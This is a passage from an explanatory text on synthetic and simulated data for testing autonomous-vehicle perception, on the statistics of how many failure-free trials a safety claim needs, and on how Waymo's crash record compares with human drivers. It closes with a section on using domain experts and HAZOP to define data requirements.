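The cheapest method, augmentation, alters real images. Simple versions mirror the image, change its brightness or add noise. Even mirroring relies on assumptions about the world. A mirrored German street has cars keeping to the left, which can help a team developing for British roads, but a "turn left" sign also becomes a "turn right" sign, so its label is wrong unless someone changes it too.

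Adding fog takes more steps. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, start with a clear daytime image and a chosen visibility V in metres. A neural network estimates the distance d(x) to whatever each pixel x shows. The software then calculates how much of the object's own light gets through the fog:

t(x) = e^(−β·d(x)), where β ≈ 3/V

It blends the clear image J with the brightness of the fog, A, to produce the foggy image I:

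I(x) = J(x)·t(x) + A·(1 − t(x))

The software estimates A from distant parts of the image, usually the sky, and keeps it within a range that the researchers measured in more than 2,000 photographs of real fog. At a visibility of 150 metres, β is 0.02, and about 20% of the light from a stop sign 80 metres away reaches the camera.

The formula assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere and that the distances are right. Everything else stays as it was on the clear day. No driver has switched on the headlights, and the road is just as busy, although real fog keeps people at home. The labels don't change either. At a visibility of 50 metres, which some of the training images had, only 0.25% of the light from a car 100 metres away gets through the fog. Nobody could see the car, but its labelled box remains, so training penalises the detector for missing it.

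Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on 270,000 images and tested them on 1,140 images of real fog from another dataset. The detector trained on clear images had an mAP of 0.065, compared with 0.063 for the one trained on synthetic fog of one density and 0.059 for the one trained on synthetic fog of several densities. The synthetic fog gave no advantage, but all three scores are very low, probably because the roads and cameras also differed between the datasets.

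Further training on a few hundred real foggy images raised the scores to about 0.25, slightly below the 0.255 of a detector trained without synthetic fog. The detectors trained with synthetic fog scored higher, at 0.257 and 0.261, only after the researchers increased the learning rate tenfold, so that training changed the network in larger steps. This is weak evidence that synthetic fog helps, because the researchers compared learning rates on the test images, and the 0.255 score comes from the original rate.

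### Building scenes in a simulator

A simulator can create a street that no camera has recorded. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, runs on Unreal Engine, a game engine. *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes* (Zhu, Lin and Wu, 2026) uses the same engine directly to recreate roads in Weishi County, in central China, where electric tricycles and roadside stalls are common.

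The researchers imported 3D models of buildings, vehicles and stalls, and based their density and spacing on 145 minutes of real video from the county. Simulated pedestrians walked along routes with random deviations. A virtual camera with the same resolution and frame rate as the real one then moved along the road. For each image, the engine also produced a map in which every class of object had its own colour, and a script drew a box around each connected patch of colour.

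Such labels depend on the script, although people often describe them as perfect. If two tricycles overlap in the image, for example, they form one patch and get one box. The scene's builders also choose many details, such as how tarmac reflects light, how far stalls stick out into the road and whether pedestrians look before they cross. If they get a detail wrong, a detector can learn the error.

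Zhu and colleagues trained 13 detectors on 4,200 real images, then repeated the training with 2,100 and with 4,200 synthetic images added. They tested every version on 517 real images. The table gives the mAP of the five largest detectors.

| Detector | Real images only | With 2,100 synthetic | With 4,200 synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.733 | 0.758 | 0.707 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.714 | 0.736 | 0.699 |
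| YOLO26m | 0.707 | 0.708 | 0.710 |
| YOLOv5mu | 0.747 | 0.743 | 0.704 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.736 | 0.692 | 0.691 |

The smaller addition of synthetic data raised five of the 13 detectors' scores, lowered seven and left one unchanged. The larger addition lowered 12, by about 0.03 on average. The researchers conclude that a moderate amount of synthetic data helps, which is true of YOLO11m, the detector that achieved the best score of all, but not of most detectors. However, the real training and test images came from the same drives, which favours training on real images alone. Synthetic scenes might help more in a county where nobody had recorded any video.

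A simulator's map can be wrong too. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) produced runway images with five tools, three based on satellite photographs and two flight simulators. A runway's coordinates differ slightly between tools, and an error of a few metres at a corner makes a label useless. The team therefore placed a virtual camera above the end of every runway, located the corners in the image and calculated their coordinates separately for each tool. It also discarded about a quarter of the planned images, some because the camera was inside a hill and others because the runway markings were missing.

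A detector trained only on images from X-Plane, one of the two flight simulators, did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four tools. Training on images from all five tools gave the best average performance. Yet the Airbus detector, also trained on X-Plane images, worked well on real runways by day. How much performance drops outside the training simulator seems to depend on the simulator, detector and task, so each team has to measure the drop for its own system.

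### Generating scenes with learned world models

A learned world model is a neural network that generates video of what happens next, which avoids most of the work of building a scene by hand. The model in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* takes as input one camera image and the path the car will follow. People can also specify where other road users will go by drawing a box for each one in every future frame.

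In training, software compresses a recorded clip into a smaller set of numbers and adds random noise, and the network learns to recover the original. To create a new clip, the network starts from noise and removes it in 30 steps, guided by the image and the path. The resulting 25-frame video has no labels except any boxes the users supplied. Chigot and colleagues chose a flight simulator over generative models partly for this reason.

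Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, has built a larger system on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Its engineers can change the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users, or describe a scene in words. The output includes lidar data and camera images.

World models rely on the future of a scene resembling the videos they trained on. They contain no equation for braking and no rule that vehicles continue to exist. In one test, a van was about to hit the car from the side, and the world model Vista generated a video in which the van vanished. Long scenes are also difficult because a model trained on recorded video has to continue from frames it generated itself. *HelloWorld* (2026) presents a driving world model that generates frames in order, as a simulation needs. That alone does not remove the mismatch between recorded and generated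 frames, so its developers also adapted the model to its own output.

### Synthetic tests need their own evidence

Synthetic training data are fairly easy to judge. If adding them improves a detector's score on real images, they are useful, even if the rain looks wrong, as it might in the synthetic images of the stop-sign example. A synthetic test is harder to judge because it doesn't include a comparison with real images. If the simulated rain is easier to see through than real rain, a detector that should fail can pass without anyone noticing.

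Testing on partly simulated data can lead a team to choose the wrong detector for real roads. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) compared detectors trained on different mixtures of real data and data from CARLA's simulated event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness. On a validation set that was 47% simulated, balanced mixtures did best, and the score dropped sharply when nearly all the training data were real. On fully real test data, the score rose more steadily with the share of real training data.

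In a safety case, a simulated test replaces a claim about real roads with a claim about simulated ones. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems, require a further claim to justify such a substitution. Here, that claim would be that the simulation matches reality in everything that affects the detector. They also recommend recording "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim. One might be that the simulated fog contains no headlights.

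Matching average scores are not enough to justify replacing real scenes with simulated ones, because the detector may fail in different scenes. Suppose a team rebuilds 200 recorded scenes in a simulator and runs the same detector on both versions. The detector misses the pedestrian in 16 real scenes and 16 simulated ones, so both miss rates are 8% and the testing gap is zero. But only four scenes appear on both lists. Engineers who used the simulator to look for dangerous scenes would miss 12 of the 16 real failures, and 12 of the 16 scenes they found would be ones where the detector sees the pedestrian in the real recording.

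Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work in which simulated tests reproduced many of the trends in real ones, but they note that researchers have studied synthetic data much less for testing than for training. They consider it especially useful for changing one condition at a time. A team could render the same junction at ten levels of fog, which no collection of real images allows, see where detection starts to fail, and then look for real images near that level. A failure in simulation tells the team what to check, even if it turns out not to happen in reality, but a pass is only as reliable as the evidence that the simulator is realistic.

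Whether generated training data prevents collisions is hard to confirm on real roads. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained two driving systems, each on generated scenes that exploited its weaknesses. In NeuroNCAP, a simulated crash test, the collision rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive. Scenes built from fixed rules reduced DiffusionDrive's rate only to 34.3%. How many real collisions the training would prevent depends on how well the simulated test matches real roads.

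### Rare events and the data behind the generator

The main objection to generated data is that a generator may be least reliable for the events it is most needed for. The driving recordings used to train it include thousands of cars slowing down at junctions, but perhaps none rolling over. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) describes the lack of data on rollovers and cars spinning on the spot as a fundamental problem that collecting more data will not solve, because these events are so rare.

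*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tested the objection. The researchers took 100 dashcam videos of real accidents and gave two established world models, Vista and GEM, the image from half a second before the collision and the path of the car. Vista generated a collision in 9% of the cases and GEM in 12%. Most often, the generated car left its given path, or the other vehicle matched its speed so that the distance never closed. A planner that used such a model to compare braking with driving on would underestimate the danger of driving on.

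The researchers then trained their own model on ordinary driving and more than 6,000 clips of real crashes. It generated a collision in 86% of the 100 cases. Its crash clips came from the same collection of accident videos as those cases, which may have given it an advantage over the other two models. It rarely added crashes to ordinary driving, generating one in 8% of uneventful clips from that collection and at most 1% of clips from the driving dataset nuScenes.

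For each new image of the dummy on the cart, software chose whether to brake or drive on by comparing the videos that a world model generated for the two actions. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the software chose to brake in all 30 frames with the new model, but in 30% of them with Vista. Before the crossing, it chose to brake unnecessarily in three of 30 frames with the new model. The test was small, with six trials and one dummy, and the model takes 23 seconds to generate each clip, far too long for use in a moving car. Still, the result suggests that real accident data can correct much of the bias.

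Accident videos are also a selective sample. They show only crashes that a dashcam caught, and nearly all of these involve human drivers, who may be tired or distracted. An automated car doesn't get tired, but it may fail to recognise an overturned lorry. For such cases, engineers can simulate the circumstances of an accident without using the video. The Adver-City dataset, which Abbaspour and colleagues describe, uses CARLA to recreate dangerous road layouts from accident reports, and adds glare and heavy fog. Such a reconstruction can place the automated car in a situation where people have crashed, though its builders must fill in whatever the report leaves out.

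Waymo relies on Genie 3, which was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos and can therefore generate things no Waymo car has encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant. This broader training probably helps the model get appearance right, as pretraining on other images helped detectors in rain and darkness. But videos don't record how a lidar pulse returns from an elephant's skin, and they may contain little information about how the animal reacts to an approaching car. Waymo's announcement gives many examples but no measurements of how closely the generated sensor data match real recordings.

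Physical models depend much less on how often an event has occurred. The fog formula works at a visibility of 50 metres as well as at 300, and the laws of motion still apply to a car that is rolling over. *ReinDriveGen* combines this advantage with a learned generator. Users move a vehicle as a set of points in three dimensions, so they decide where a spinning car is, and the network only has to make it look real. Physics helps less with people, because no formula predicts whether a child will run back for a ball.

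Domain experts can check some of what the formulas leave out, but a general impression of realism is a poor guide. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people without special training pairs of foggy images, one from their own method and one from an older dataset. They preferred the new method's fog in 93% of 440 comparisons. But detectors pretrained on that fog and then trained on real fog scored 0.272, compared with 0.279 for detectors pretrained on fog from an older method that used the same distance estimates. That difference is within the normal variation between training runs. Experts are more useful when they check particular facts. A pilot can say whether the runway lights have the right pattern, and an accident investigator can say whether a van hit at a given angle would spin or tip over.

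## What test data can and cannot show about safety

Even with realistic scenes and careful labels, a test covers only a sample of the situations an autonomous system will meet. A detector that passes every trial can still fail on the road, and the number of trials limits how low a failure rate a team can demonstrate.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose a detector fails in a share p of all cases. If trials are independent, it gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, a team needs so many trials that a detector with that rate would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

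(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The shortcut 3/p works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the team needs 29,956 trials without a failure. If it sees one failure, it needs about 47,000 trials in total. If it repairs the fault, it has a new detector and must start counting again.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Road crashes in the United States then killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show that its rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night more than 12 years. Some years later the safety specialist Phil Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that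 Waymo, then giving 50,000 paid rides a week, might need 20 years without a fatality. By September 2026 Waymo was giving more than 500,000 a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). At that rate, it would need about two years.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the RAND estimate. But its record includes a fatal crash. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes how a human driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars at 98 mph in January 2025, killing a person in one car and pushing that car into an empty Waymo. The Waymo was not at fault, but the death counts because the national death rate also includes people killed by someone else's car. Counting one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo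 reports no separate result for fatalities because it has too few miles.

The calculation leaves out what engineers know from other sources, such as component tests. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes using such knowledge as a starting estimate and then updating it with road data. This can reduce the number of miles needed, but only to the extent that the starting estimate is justified.

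### A condition missing from the test

The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. Suppose snow makes up 1% of a car's use and none of the 29,956 trials includes it. The team can claim a failure rate below 0.0001 for the other 99%, but it has no evidence about snow. If the detector always fails in snow, then

overall failure rate = 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101

This rate is about 100 times the rate that the test seemed to support. Ten times as many trials without snow would lower it only to 0.0100.

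Adding snow in its natural proportion would give about 300 snowy trials. If none of them ends in failure, they support a failure rate of at most 1% in snow, not 0.01%. Supporting the lower figure would take about 30,000 snowy trials without a failure.

An operational profile, as Dong and colleagues use the term, describes how people will use a system by assigning a probability to every kind of input. They estimate reliability as the chance that the system misclassifies an input drawn from that profile. A detector running the same software therefore has different failure rates in Phoenix and Oslo. Testing against an operational profile was already established practice for conventional software, but Dong and colleagues knew of only two studies that explicitly did so for learned components.

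### Frames that fail together

A camera running at 30 frames a second records 29,956 frames in under 17 minutes, but these frames are far from independent trials. As in the earlier stop-sign example, one fog bank can spoil all of the roughly 130 frames that show a sign, so a detector can succeed in 95% of frames and still miss one sign in 20 completely.

Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If each sign appears in m frames, and ρ is the correlation between results for frames of the same sign, then N frames are worth roughly

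N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent trials. For 230 signs with 130 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, the 29,900 frames are worth about 460 trials. Without a failure, they support a rate of about 1 in 150.

Counting signs is simpler. In the earlier stop-sign example, the car was allowed to miss one sign in 2,000, and showing that it meets this limit takes 5,990 signs without a miss. At 20 signs per 1,000 miles, the car must drive about 300,000 miles. The signs are still not fully independent if the car passes the same few hundred junctions every week, or if a single storm covers half the test. A careful team identifies what could affect many trials at once, such as a dirty lens, a day's weather or a faulty map, and includes many separate instances of each in the test.

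### Test scenes the detector already knows

A test result also loses value if the test scenes overlap with the training data, as they do in nuScenes and Argoverse 2. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja et al., 2024) found that more than 80% of the validation and test samples in nuScenes lay within five metres of a training sample, as did 40% of those in Argoverse 2. When the data were separated by location, the mean average precision of some mapping methods fell by more than 45 points. Poh and colleagues' experiment with the driving model LTF suggests that memorisation is the cause.

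The size of the error depends on how much the test and training data overlap. Suppose 40% of the junctions in a test also occur in the training data, and a detector misses 1% of signs at familiar junctions but 6% at new ones. The measured miss rate is then 4%, but a car that enters a new town will miss 6% of signs.

Some tests should include familiar places. A robotaxi that serves only central Phoenix will keep driving through junctions it has trained on, so a test at those junctions represents its use fairly well. But the result cannot support a claim about another city, or about Phoenix after a road there has been rebuilt.

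Leakage can also happen slowly. Carmakers collect a system's errors, correct the labels, retrain the model and release it again, a cycle that Abbaspour and colleagues call a data flywheel. If errors from the verification data enter this cycle, the next model trains on data meant for testing it. Even a team that keeps the verification images out of training passes on some information about them when it tells developers which scenes failed. A team that tests a pretrained network on a public dataset often cannot find out whether the network's original training data included those images.

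### Hard cases and the rate on the road

Dong and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which aims to find as many failures as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates how often failures will occur in use. A test in which hard cases are more common than they are in use suits debug testing.

A team can get an operational estimate from an enriched test by weighting each condition by its share of use. In this invented example, half the test signs are in fog:

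| Condition | Share of use | Signs tested | Signs missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1% | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Clear | 99% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |

The raw miss rate is 21 in 2,000, or 1.05%. The weighted rate is 0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.12%, which is about a ninth of the raw rate.

Weighting the results by how often fog occurs requires a reliable figure for that frequency. It also assumes that the foggy signs in the test are representative, and it does not correct the bias if engineers picked the worst ones they could find. The team has learned a lot about misses in fog, but the overall miss rate is still uncertain, mostly because one miss in 1,000 in clear weather is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.003% to 0.56%.

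A short test can show that a system is unsafe if it crashes often. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source system designed to drive without human supervision, in simulation and on a track in Michigan. It had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they checked, and it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. At that rate, the chance of driving 1,000 miles without a crash is 5%, so a few days of testing would show that the system is unsafe. A system that crashes as rarely as a person would have to drive about a million miles before its chance of having no crash fell to 5%. The researchers also found dangerous scenarios that nobody had known about, which a crash rate alone would not have revealed.

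### Estimating the share of unseen conditions

Since a missing condition can outweigh thousands of successful trials, it would help to know how much of a system's use consists of conditions that the data lack. The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of Alan Turing's and I. J. Good's work as wartime codebreakers, gives an answer without anyone having to name those conditions. If f₁ is the number of conditions that occur exactly once in n independent observations, then

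share of use in unseen conditions ≈ f₁ / n

To see why, we can remove one observation at random and treat it as the next to arrive. Its condition is new to the remaining data only if it occurred exactly once in the full dataset, and the chance of picking such an observation is f₁/n.

Suppose a team classifies 200 trips by their most difficult condition and counts 150 clear trips, 30 with light rain, 12 with heavy rain, 5 with fog, and one each with hail, smoke and a burst water main. Three of the 200 trips had a condition that occurred only once, so the estimate is that about 1.5% of future trips will involve a condition not on the list. If the system might fail on all of those trips, its failure rate per trip could be as high as 1.5%, no matter how well it did on the others.

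The estimate is rough when it is based on only three trips. A condition that occurs on one trip in 200 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 200 trips. The estimate also depends on what the team counts. If the team counts frames instead of trips, the burst water main appears in hundreds of them, no condition occurs exactly once, and the estimate falls to zero although the team knows no more than before. Finer categories raise the estimate, because splitting "fog" by density and time of day creates more conditions that occur once. Like coverage counts, the estimate means little without the list of features it is based on.

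Good–Turing also assumes that future trips come from the same mix as past ones. Data from a Texan summer may contain no winter conditions, so the estimate would be far too low for January in Colorado. The estimate also doesn't show which conditions are missing or how dangerous they are.

### Robotaxi fleets and human drivers

Large robotaxi fleets now test autonomous driving on real streets, under conditions that no team could reproduce in advance. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, because it publishes how many miles its cars drive without anyone at the wheel.

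Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has required from operators of automated vehicles since 2021. It compares these with police-reported crashes and mileage for human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it raises the human injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. The latest results cover five metropolitan areas up to June 2026.

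*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. The researchers read accounts of 977 crashes and other incidents from several companies between 2021 and 2024. They removed those on private land, those with a human driving, and those that were not really crashes, which left 736. They judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in only 159 of these, of which 64 involved a driverless Waymo.

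A third comparison, on which the insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo, uses insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises it.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer |
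| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes in which any airbag opened | 82% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crashes a person would report to police | 68% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Injury crashes | 81% fewer |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Property damage claims | 88% fewer |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Bodily injury claims | 92% fewer |

The three methods use different human data and reach similar results, so one bad assumption is very unlikely to explain the whole difference. However, Waymo supplied the mileage for the first two, and the IIHS judgements drew on an operator's own accounts of its crashes. Even if Teoh and colleagues had missed half of the crashes they should have counted, Waymo's rate would still be 37% below the human rate.

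When Waymo's crash rate is compared with that of human drivers, almost all the uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes. Waymo's figures imply about 58 serious crashes at the human rate and three for its own cars. Chance variation in a count of three leaves the reduction somewhere between about 85% and 99%. Infobae points out that Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the three trillion miles that Americans drive each year, but this matters less than it seems to, because a larger sample of human driving would hardly narrow that range.

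For rarer outcomes, there are too few crashes to draw reliable conclusions. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles, but only about 1.1 would be expected at the rate of the human drivers in their study. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over that distance. They also found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% above the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes.

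### Objections to the comparisons

The choice of human benchmark affects the result more than the headline figures suggest. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark used by Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for only a factor of about 1.5 in this gap. Much of the rest is probably geographic, because the IIHS benchmark covers a wider urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo's gives more weight to the busy streets its cars use. In San Francisco, Waymo has 90% fewer injury crashes than humans by its own count and 76% fewer by the IIHS count.

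Both benchmarks include drunk and distracted drivers, so beating them is a modest goal for a machine, which cannot be drunk or distracted. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a fleet "safe". *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) also criticizes industry figures in general for using average drivers as the benchmark, since many of them drive older cars without safety technology. The insurance study tested this for Waymo by comparing it with the newest human-driven cars. The reductions shrank only slightly, to 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries.

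Empty cars are a more serious complication, because a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes from all US operators with a national sample of police-reported ones. Someone was injured in 66% of the human crashes and 28% of the driverless ones, but in 44% of those in which the driverless car had people inside. Empty vehicles therefore explain about 42% of the gap. These figures show how often a crash causes injury, so they do not reduce Waymo's advantage in crashes per mile by the same proportion. Airbags open whether or not a seat is occupied, and Waymo's 82% reduction in airbag crashes suggests that most of the benefit is real.

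Jang also compared the kinds of crashes that driverless and human-driven vehicles have. The share of crashes involving only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human-driven ones, depending on the definitions. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was similarly low, although that result depends more on how accurately a language model classified the crash reports. The method does not require mileage data, so it can include every operator, but it cannot show whether any operator's vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers do.

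No one can calculate a crash rate per mile for most of Waymo's competitors. Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in Austin between their launch in June 2025 and January 2026, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Without the number of miles driven, we can't tell whether that record is good or terrible. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and the institute's president considers the present system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

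One recent report reached the opposite conclusion about Waymo. Researchers at Hunter College in New York and the advocacy group Open Plans compared its cars with the city's professional ride-hail drivers, who are a more demanding benchmark than the average motorist. Gothamist's *are waymo robotaxis actually safer than nyc uber and taxi drivers* reports that Waymo had 1.5 times as many crashes involving death or serious injury per mile. But Miller found that the San Francisco crash at 98 mph accounts for a third of that figure, and without it the ratio falls to 1.0. A fair recount would also have to remove crashes that ride-hail drivers could not have avoided, but a result that a single crash can change this much is no basis for a ranking. The researchers have also pointed to discrepancies in the city's data on serious ride-hail crashes.

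Waymo's cities have little snow, and its benchmarks also leave out snow. The comparison is therefore fair to both sides, but it provides no evidence about winter driving. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon begin driving without a human in Denver, where snow is common.

### One bad situation in a good record

Waymo argues that its crash rates could not be so low if its cars failed to handle many of the challenges that human drivers face. This argument is convincing for common challenges, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but not for rare ones. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* lists flooded streets, construction zones and school buses among the situations that Waymo's cars have handled badly, all in years when their average crash rates were excellent.

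Self-driving cars can injure far fewer people than human drivers overall and still fail every time in a rare situation. Waymo's figures imply about 1,024 injury crashes over 271 million miles at the human rate, and 183 for its own cars. If a situation arose once every five million miles and the cars injured someone every time, it would add 54 crashes over that distance. The total would be 237, and the company could still report 77% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82%.

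Many dangerous acts do not appear in crash statistics. A car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody. If it does so 1,000 times and hits a child once, the other 999 violations do not appear in injury statistics. In a related criticism reported by Infobae, Koopman says that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations and play down edge cases.

Cars that run the same software share its faults, whereas one human driver's error at a flooded road does not make the next driver more likely to repeat it. A single recorded failure in a particular situation can therefore be strong evidence about thousands of vehicles, even when it barely changes the overall failure rate. Teams need to report results by situation as well as overall, with a separate limit for each serious hazard.

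### After a software update

A fleet's safety record reflects only the software versions that were driving when the data was collected. Waymo combines the figures for all versions that have driven without a human driver since the service began, because dividing the miles among versions would leave too few crashes for reliable statistics. The company says that recent miles carry the most weight because the fleet has grown quickly, and that it assesses every new version separately before release.

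Pooling data across versions of a driving system can hide a decline in safety. Suppose older versions drove 250 million miles with 0.67 injury crashes per million, and a new one drives 20 million miles at twice that rate. The combined rate rises only to 0.72, still 81% below the human benchmark. Counted separately, the new version would have about 27 injury crashes instead of the 13 expected at the old rate, which would be a good reason to investigate.

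A new version takes longer to build a safety record for rare outcomes than for common ones. Waymo added about 50 million miles between its last two reports. Human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes in that distance, so a version with none or one would already look clearly safer. The IIHS data suggest only about one fatal crash in the same distance, so 50 million miles would provide almost no evidence about whether a version causes fewer deaths.

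An update can invalidate earlier test results, depending on what it changes. New wording on the passenger screen should not affect braking, but retraining a detector can alter its response to any image, including those it used to get right. Engineers therefore cannot test only the condition they meant to improve. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* recommends documenting where a system does poorly, where it outperforms a normal driver, and how an update might change those areas.

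One inexpensive check is to run the old and new versions on the same recordings and examine every case that the old one passed and the new one fails. If 29,956 recordings contain 40 such cases, the team should look at all 40, even if the new version passes more recordings overall. But the traffic in a recording doesn't react to the car. If the new version brakes earlier, the vehicle behind still behaves as it did when it was recorded, so the team also needs simulation or road tests to find out what would have happened.

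## What domain experts contribute and how teams work with them

Domain experts can tell a team which hazards are serious, which the team needs to know before it can set a limit for each one. A recording may show that a car passed 60 centimetres from a cyclist, but not whether that was acceptable. Experts can judge this because they have worked in the field, trained for it or lived with its risks.

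### Decisions that need more than data

The table gives examples for a self-driving car in a city. In a hospital, clinicians would make many of the same decisions.

| Decision | Example | People likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm | Is it a safety failure to make a wheelchair user wait in the middle of the road? | Affected road users, safety engineers, lawyers |
| Which conditions matter | Does low winter sun blind the camera on certain streets? | Sensor specialists, local drivers |
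| What a label means | Is a person pushing a bicycle a pedestrian? | Safety engineers, lawyers, developers who use the label |
| Which error is worse | Is it worse to miss a pedestrian or to brake hard for a shadow? | Safety engineers, accident investigators |
| What people actually do | Where do people cross when the nearest crosswalk is far away? | Bus drivers, residents, operators of test vehicles |

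The choice between errors shows most clearly what data leave out. Suppose a detector gives a probability p that an object is a pedestrian. If C_miss is the harm from ignoring a real pedestrian and C_false is the harm from braking for nothing, braking does less expected harm when

p · C_miss > (1 − p) · C_false, so p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If failing to brake for a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as braking for no reason, the car should brake once the probability that a pedestrian is in its path reaches 1%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Data can help engineers estimate that probability and how often hard braking causes a rear-end collision, but people still have to decide how to weigh a pedestrian's death against a passenger's neck injury.

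No single person can make all these decisions. Heyn and colleagues interviewed engineers in the Swedish car industry in groups because they did not expect one person to have experience of perception software, data science, requirements and safety. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023), which draws on the same interviews, reports that one participant wondered how to define coverage for child pedestrians. A team could sort children by the size of their bounding boxes, which a vision engineer can easily do, or by their surroundings, but the participant also wanted enough variety among the children themselves. A school crossing guard is more likely than a vision engineer to mention children who turn round halfway across the road to fetch something they dropped.

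Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 publications on machine-learning systems that referred to experts or expertise. Many did not define the terms, and researchers rarely sought knowledge from outside formal education and professional certification. That is a weakness for road safety, because teams may overlook people such as crossing guards, who know how people cross a particular street but have no certificate in it.

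### Three guide words for a pedestrian dataset

HAZOP, the guide-word method introduced earlier, makes the search for hazards more systematic than simply asking experts what could go wrong, which yields only what they happen to think of at the time. It comes from the chemical industry of the early 1970s. In an example from *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), an interdisciplinary team considers a valve that lets through "too much" flow.

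The team divides a learned system into parts and lists the attributes of each. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) notes that choosing those attributes relies on expert knowledge. In a hypothetical set of pedestrian recordings for a car that drives in a city by day and night, the attributes are where people cross, how old they are and how annotators label them.

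| Guide word | Deviation in the data | Possible result | Data requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No recording shows anyone crossing at night away from a crosswalk | The car reacts late to such a person, and no test reveals it | Verification data contain at least 3,000 separate crossings of this kind |
| Less | Children are too rare to test separately | A good overall score hides a high miss rate for children | Verification data contain at least 3,000 separate encounters with children |
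| Wrong | Annotators label people pushing bicycles as cyclists | The car expects them to ride along the lane | An audit of 3,000 people pushing bicycles finds no wrong label |

The number 3,000 comes from applying the 3/p rule to an accepted failure rate of 1 in 1,000, not from HAZOP. A team that cannot find 3,000 night crossings can still test on 200. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing pedestrian detection under which the team would report the performance measured on such a small sample and state that the evidence for that condition is weak.

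A HAZOP team considers one deviation at a time, so it may miss a danger that arises only when several occur together. With 20 attributes and seven guide words, the team has 140 deviations to discuss but almost 10,000 pairs of deviations. *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) warns of this combinatorial explosion and adds that success also depends on how team members interact. The standard guide words also need adapting because they do not cover the specific tasks of an automated vehicle.

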